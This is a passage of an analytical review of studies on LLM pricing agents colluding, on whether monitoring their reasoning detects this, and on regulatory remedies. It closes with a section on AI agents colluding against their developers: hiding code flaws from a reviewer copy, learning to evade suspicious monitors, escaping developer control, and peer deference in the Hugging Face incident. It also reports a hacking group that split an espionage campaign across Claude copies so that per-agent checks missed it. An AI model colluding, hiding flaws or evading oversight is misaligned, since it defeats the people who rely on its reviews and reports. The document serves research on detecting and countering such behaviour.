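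Developers publish few tests of groups of agents. Anderson looked at system cards, the documents in which developers report how they tested a model, and found only Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests of group capabilities for Opus 5. He also describes a 2025 case in which a hacking group had Claude split an espionage campaign into tasks and hand them to other copies of Claude. Checks on individual agents missed the misuse because each task looked harmless by itself.

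Testing groups of models is hard because there are so many possible groups. Ten models can form 55 different pairs and 715 different groups of four, if a group can include several copies of the same model. Results from one group may not apply to another. In Lee's four-seller markets, one mixture of models colluded almost fully, while another hardly colluded at all.

### Reading the agents' reasoning

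Language models write down reasoning before they act, so a monitor could look for collusion there. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) examined whether pricing agents' reasoning matches their behavior, and whether agents whose reasoning matches collude less. Nine language models competed against copies of themselves in the usual two-seller market, and eight of them also did so in a three-seller market. In each of a run's 300 rounds, the agents saw the previous prices and their own total profit, then reasoned step by step before choosing a price.

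For each two-seller run, Lee and Park drew two maps of cause and effect, one from the reasoning and one from the numerical data. For the first, another language model listed every claim in the reasoning that one thing affects another, such as the rival's price affecting the agent's own, and Lee and Park kept the claims that appeared in at least five rounds. The second map has a link from the rival's price to the agent's price if, for example, the rival's past prices improve a prediction of the agent's next price. The structural score is 1 if both maps contain the same links in the same directions.

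They also compared stated and actual intentions. They classified the reasoning in each round as competitive, cooperative or neutral by its wording, and each price by whether it was below, above or close to the rival's last price. The intent gap is 0 if the two classifications have the same proportion of each category over a run, and 1 if they have no categories in common.

The table shows the four models that earned more than the competitive profit when there were two sellers, and the model that earned the least. A profit score of 0 means competitive profit and 1 means monopoly profit.

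| Model | Profit score, two sellers | Structural score, two sellers | Intent gap, two sellers | Profit score, three sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 | 0.35 | −1.57 |

GPT-5 had the highest structural score of all nine models and still earned more than it would have under competition. Lee and Park found no reliable relationship between structural scores and profits, although with nine models they could have detected only a strong one. An agent that reasons accurately can still collude, because collusion may be what it is accurately describing. For example, it may correctly write that its rival would match any price cut, and correctly decide to leave its own price alone for that reason.

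The paper's subtitle overstates the evidence by saying that monitoring the reasoning "cannot detect collusion." Lee and Park say that a regulator could have identified coordination from the reasoning of the Claude models, which stated cooperative intentions and priced accordingly. They tested whether a mismatch between reasoning and behavior is a warning sign of collusion and found that it isn't, but they did not test whether a monitor could identify the colluding agents by reading their reasoning. Their more modest conclusion, that such monitoring is not enough by itself, is reasonable.

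Their measures are also least informative when collusion is most stable. If both sellers hold the same high price, each price is close to the rival's last one and counts as neutral instead of cooperative. Statistical tests can't show what a constant price depends on. An agent that keeps its price high because it fears retaliation could get a low structural score even if its reasoning is accurate. This may explain some of the mismatch for Sonnet 4.5, which in one three-seller run settled near the monopoly price within 20 rounds and stayed there.

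The two-seller profit scores are probably too high. Lee and Park's appendix gives a competitive profit of 0.183 and a monopoly profit of 0.316, but the market they describe has profits of 0.223 and 0.337. If they used the appendix figures to calculate the scores, GPT-5's score should be about 0.30 instead of 0.56, and Haiku 4.5's only 0.08. GPT-5's profit would still be above the competitive level, so the main finding would hold.

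Lee and Park recommend that regulators look primarily at the prices themselves, which sellers can't hide. They also suggest giving an agent hypothetical prices from its rival to check whether it responds as its reasoning implies, though the agent might recognize the test.

### Warnings, damages and a third seller

An authority that finds collusion also needs a way to stop it. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tried three remedies on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, using the market and prompts of Fish and colleagues. With the P1 prompt, which includes an instruction not to undermine profitability, sellers without a remedy charged 1.73 on average, a collusion index of 0.57. With P2, they already charged slightly less than the competitive price, so the P1 results are more useful.

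The first remedy was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. It lowered the index to 0.24, but prices stayed above the competitive level in six of seven runs.

The second remedy reduced each seller's profit by the damages it could expect to pay. Garra multiplied the seller's accumulated overcharge by a probability of detection, which rose with the average market price. The index fell to 0.08. The agents saw their reduced profits but not the rule that reduced them, and a keyword search of their plans found no clear sign that they had inferred the rule.

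Garra based this remedy on a 2005 model by Harrington, in which damages change the price a cartel eventually settles on but a fixed fine does not. Suppose each colluding seller in the two-seller market expects to pay a fine of 0.05 per period, whatever price they agree on. Their best joint price is still 1.925, and only a fine above 0.114 would deter them from colluding. If they instead expect to pay back half of what they overcharge customers, their best joint price falls to about 1.82. If they expect to pay back all of it, they gain nothing by charging more than the competitive price of 1.473. Garra did not test a fixed fine, so we can't confirm from the experiment that damages work better on language models.

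The third remedy added a seller that set random prices around the old competitive price. The language-model sellers then charged 1.33 on average, less than the new competitive benchmark of about 1.38. A third seller takes customers from the other two whether or not it disrupts their coordination, and Garra did not separate these effects. Prices below the benchmark suggest that the agents were making mistakes as well as competing.

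All these figures come from one model and seven runs per condition. Real damages may arrive years after the overcharge, and they would influence a pricing agent only if the firm built them into its instructions or reward. Where tacit collusion is lawful, customers can't claim damages.

### Rules with public enforcement

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested fines in a market where two firms choose how much of two products to make, instead of choosing prices. Prices fall as the firms' total output rises. Each firm can make a different one of the products more cheaply, and they can collude by dividing the market so that each makes only that product.

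The study set out to replicate a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which each firm can make one product at a unit cost of 40 and another at 50. When the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and both products sell for about 63. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, the price rises to 70 and profits rise by 25 percent.

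Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran 90 markets under each of three regimes, using six pairings of three language models. The first regime had no rules, and the second put a written ban on collusion in the prompts. In the third, a program monitored the published quantities for signs of collusion, such as each firm concentrating on one product. It first warned firms, then fined them 35 to 100 percent of a round's profit, and finally suspended them from the market. The firms saw their status every round and could return to good standing.

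| Regime | Average severity of collusion, from 0 to 4 | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.1 | 50% |
| Written ban | 3.0 | 44% |
| Enforced rules | 1.8 | 6% |

The enforced rules reduced collusion in all six pairings. The written ban had no reliable effect, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more under it. In the study by Keppo and colleagues, however, GPT-5 Mini sellers obeyed a similar instruction. Collusion may be harder for a model to recognize in the quantity market, where concentrating on the product a firm makes most cheaply looks like ordinary good business.

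The enforced rules rest on the assumption that agents behave like the AI henchmen O'Keefe and colleagues describe, and stop colluding once the expected penalty outweighs the gain. The results fit this assumption but don't prove it, because the firms also received regular notices about their status and how to improve it. Testing the same notices without fines would show how much the fines mattered.

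A more serious problem is that the severity scale measures specialization and concentration, which are also among the signs that trigger fines. Firms could learn to spread their production just enough to avoid the fines while keeping total output low. Profits were 16 percent lower under the enforced rules than without them, which suggests that competition increased. But the fines probably account for part of the drop, so we can't tell how much customers gained.

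### Protecting sellers who undercut

An authority could make price cuts more profitable instead of making collusion less profitable. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* proposes an "order book" that protects a seller from retaliation. Suppose petrol stations have been charging 1.80. An intermediary finds drivers, representing half of total demand, who will commit to buying at 1.56 for the next five periods. It then offers their business to any station that will supply them at that price. The other stations can still retaliate by cutting their prices, but they can't win these customers back during the five periods. In the paper's example, the station that accepts the offer would earn 0.38 per period during the retaliation instead of 0.20.

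To test the idea, the paper trained 100 pairs of neural-network sellers with the order book and 100 without it. The sellers couldn't observe the order book, only the profits it led to. The order book lowered the average price from 11.75 to 6.23 percent above the competitive level, removing 47 percent of the overcharge. When the sellers had different costs, it removed 36 percent. A seller forced to make a large price cut lost money without the order book but made money with it, because retaliation cost the seller less. This is good evidence that the order book worked as intended.

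The design assumes that a reward-punishment scheme keeps prices high. Like Harrington's proposed ban, it would therefore do little about the memoryless sellers that Asker and colleagues studied, unless those sellers happened to try a large enough price cut and gained the extra sales. The order book also requires customers who buy repeatedly and can commit in advance, as with petrol or generic medicines.

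The remedies make different assumptions about why collusion persists, and the wrong choice could waste a lot of effort.

| Remedy | Result without it | Result with it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | Index of 0.57 | Index of 0.24 | Agents respond to instructions |
| Expected damages | Index of 0.57 | Index of 0.08 | Agents notice that high prices earn less |
| Random third seller | Index of 0.57 | Index of −0.37, on a new benchmark | Two sellers coordinate more easily than three |
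| Enforced rules | Severe collusion in 50% of runs | Severe collusion in 6% of runs | Collusion is visible and the penalty outweighs the gain |
| Order book | Index of 0.38 | Index of 0.20 | Fear of retaliation prevents price cuts |

The effect of damages seems to depend least on how the collusion arose. Damages reduce the profit from a high price whether sellers hold it through threats or by mistake, and a seller stuck at such a price would have more reason to try other prices. But calculating damages requires knowing the competitive price. Garra could compute it from the demand function, which no real authority knows exactly. The order book avoids this problem because it needs only a recent market price.

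### Agents that might coordinate against their developers

If one AI system reviews code that another has written and the two cooperate to hide flaws, the review is worthless. Hammond and colleagues point out that several proposals for making AI safe depend on systems not cooperating in this way. Their definition of collusion also covers agents that never had a reason to compete but work together toward a goal that people don't want. Cooperation between such agents may be harder to break up than collusion between sellers, because each seller is tempted to undercut the other.

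The case for testing agents in groups also applies to code review, because the reviewer might be reliable with every author except a copy of itself. It is less clear what the test should measure. A price of 1.73 is too high because the competitive price is 1.473, but no similar calculation gives the right amount of agreement between an author and a reviewer. The developer could instead create a benchmark by planting known flaws. If, for example, the reviewer found 90 of 100 flaws in code written by people but only 50 of 100 equally difficult ones in code written by its copy, the developer would have good reason to be suspicious. This works only for the kinds of flaws the developer thinks of planting, and only if the agents don't recognize the test.

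The harm is also harder to measure. An authority can add up what customers overpaid, but a hidden flaw may do no visible damage until someone exploits it. Agents also don't have to reveal the flaw to anyone, whereas sellers have to show customers their prices. Anderson warns that punishing agents whenever another model finds their behavior suspicious might teach them to misbehave more subtly, or to collude to hide their behavior from that model.

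Fines and damages work only while an authority can collect them. In the quantity market, the firms could not switch off the program that fined them. Agents that escaped their developer's control would also escape any penalties it imposed, so deterrence is weakest in the case that worries people most.

Another option is to pair different models. Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family than the agents they watch. The quantity market gives some reason for caution, because without rules, pairs of different models had an average severity of 3.2, compared with 3.0 for pairs of the same model. But the models in that market could coordinate through public quantities, while two models hiding something from a developer might need a shared understanding that different models lack.

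The closest equivalent of the order book would be to reward agents for reporting others and protect them from retaliation. That could work on agents that cooperate because they benefit from it. It would be less effective on agents like those in the Hugging Face incident, some of which risked their own results to help the group. If those agents deferred to their peers because of a habit learned in training, as OpenAI believes, changing the training would be a more direct remedy than rewarding them.
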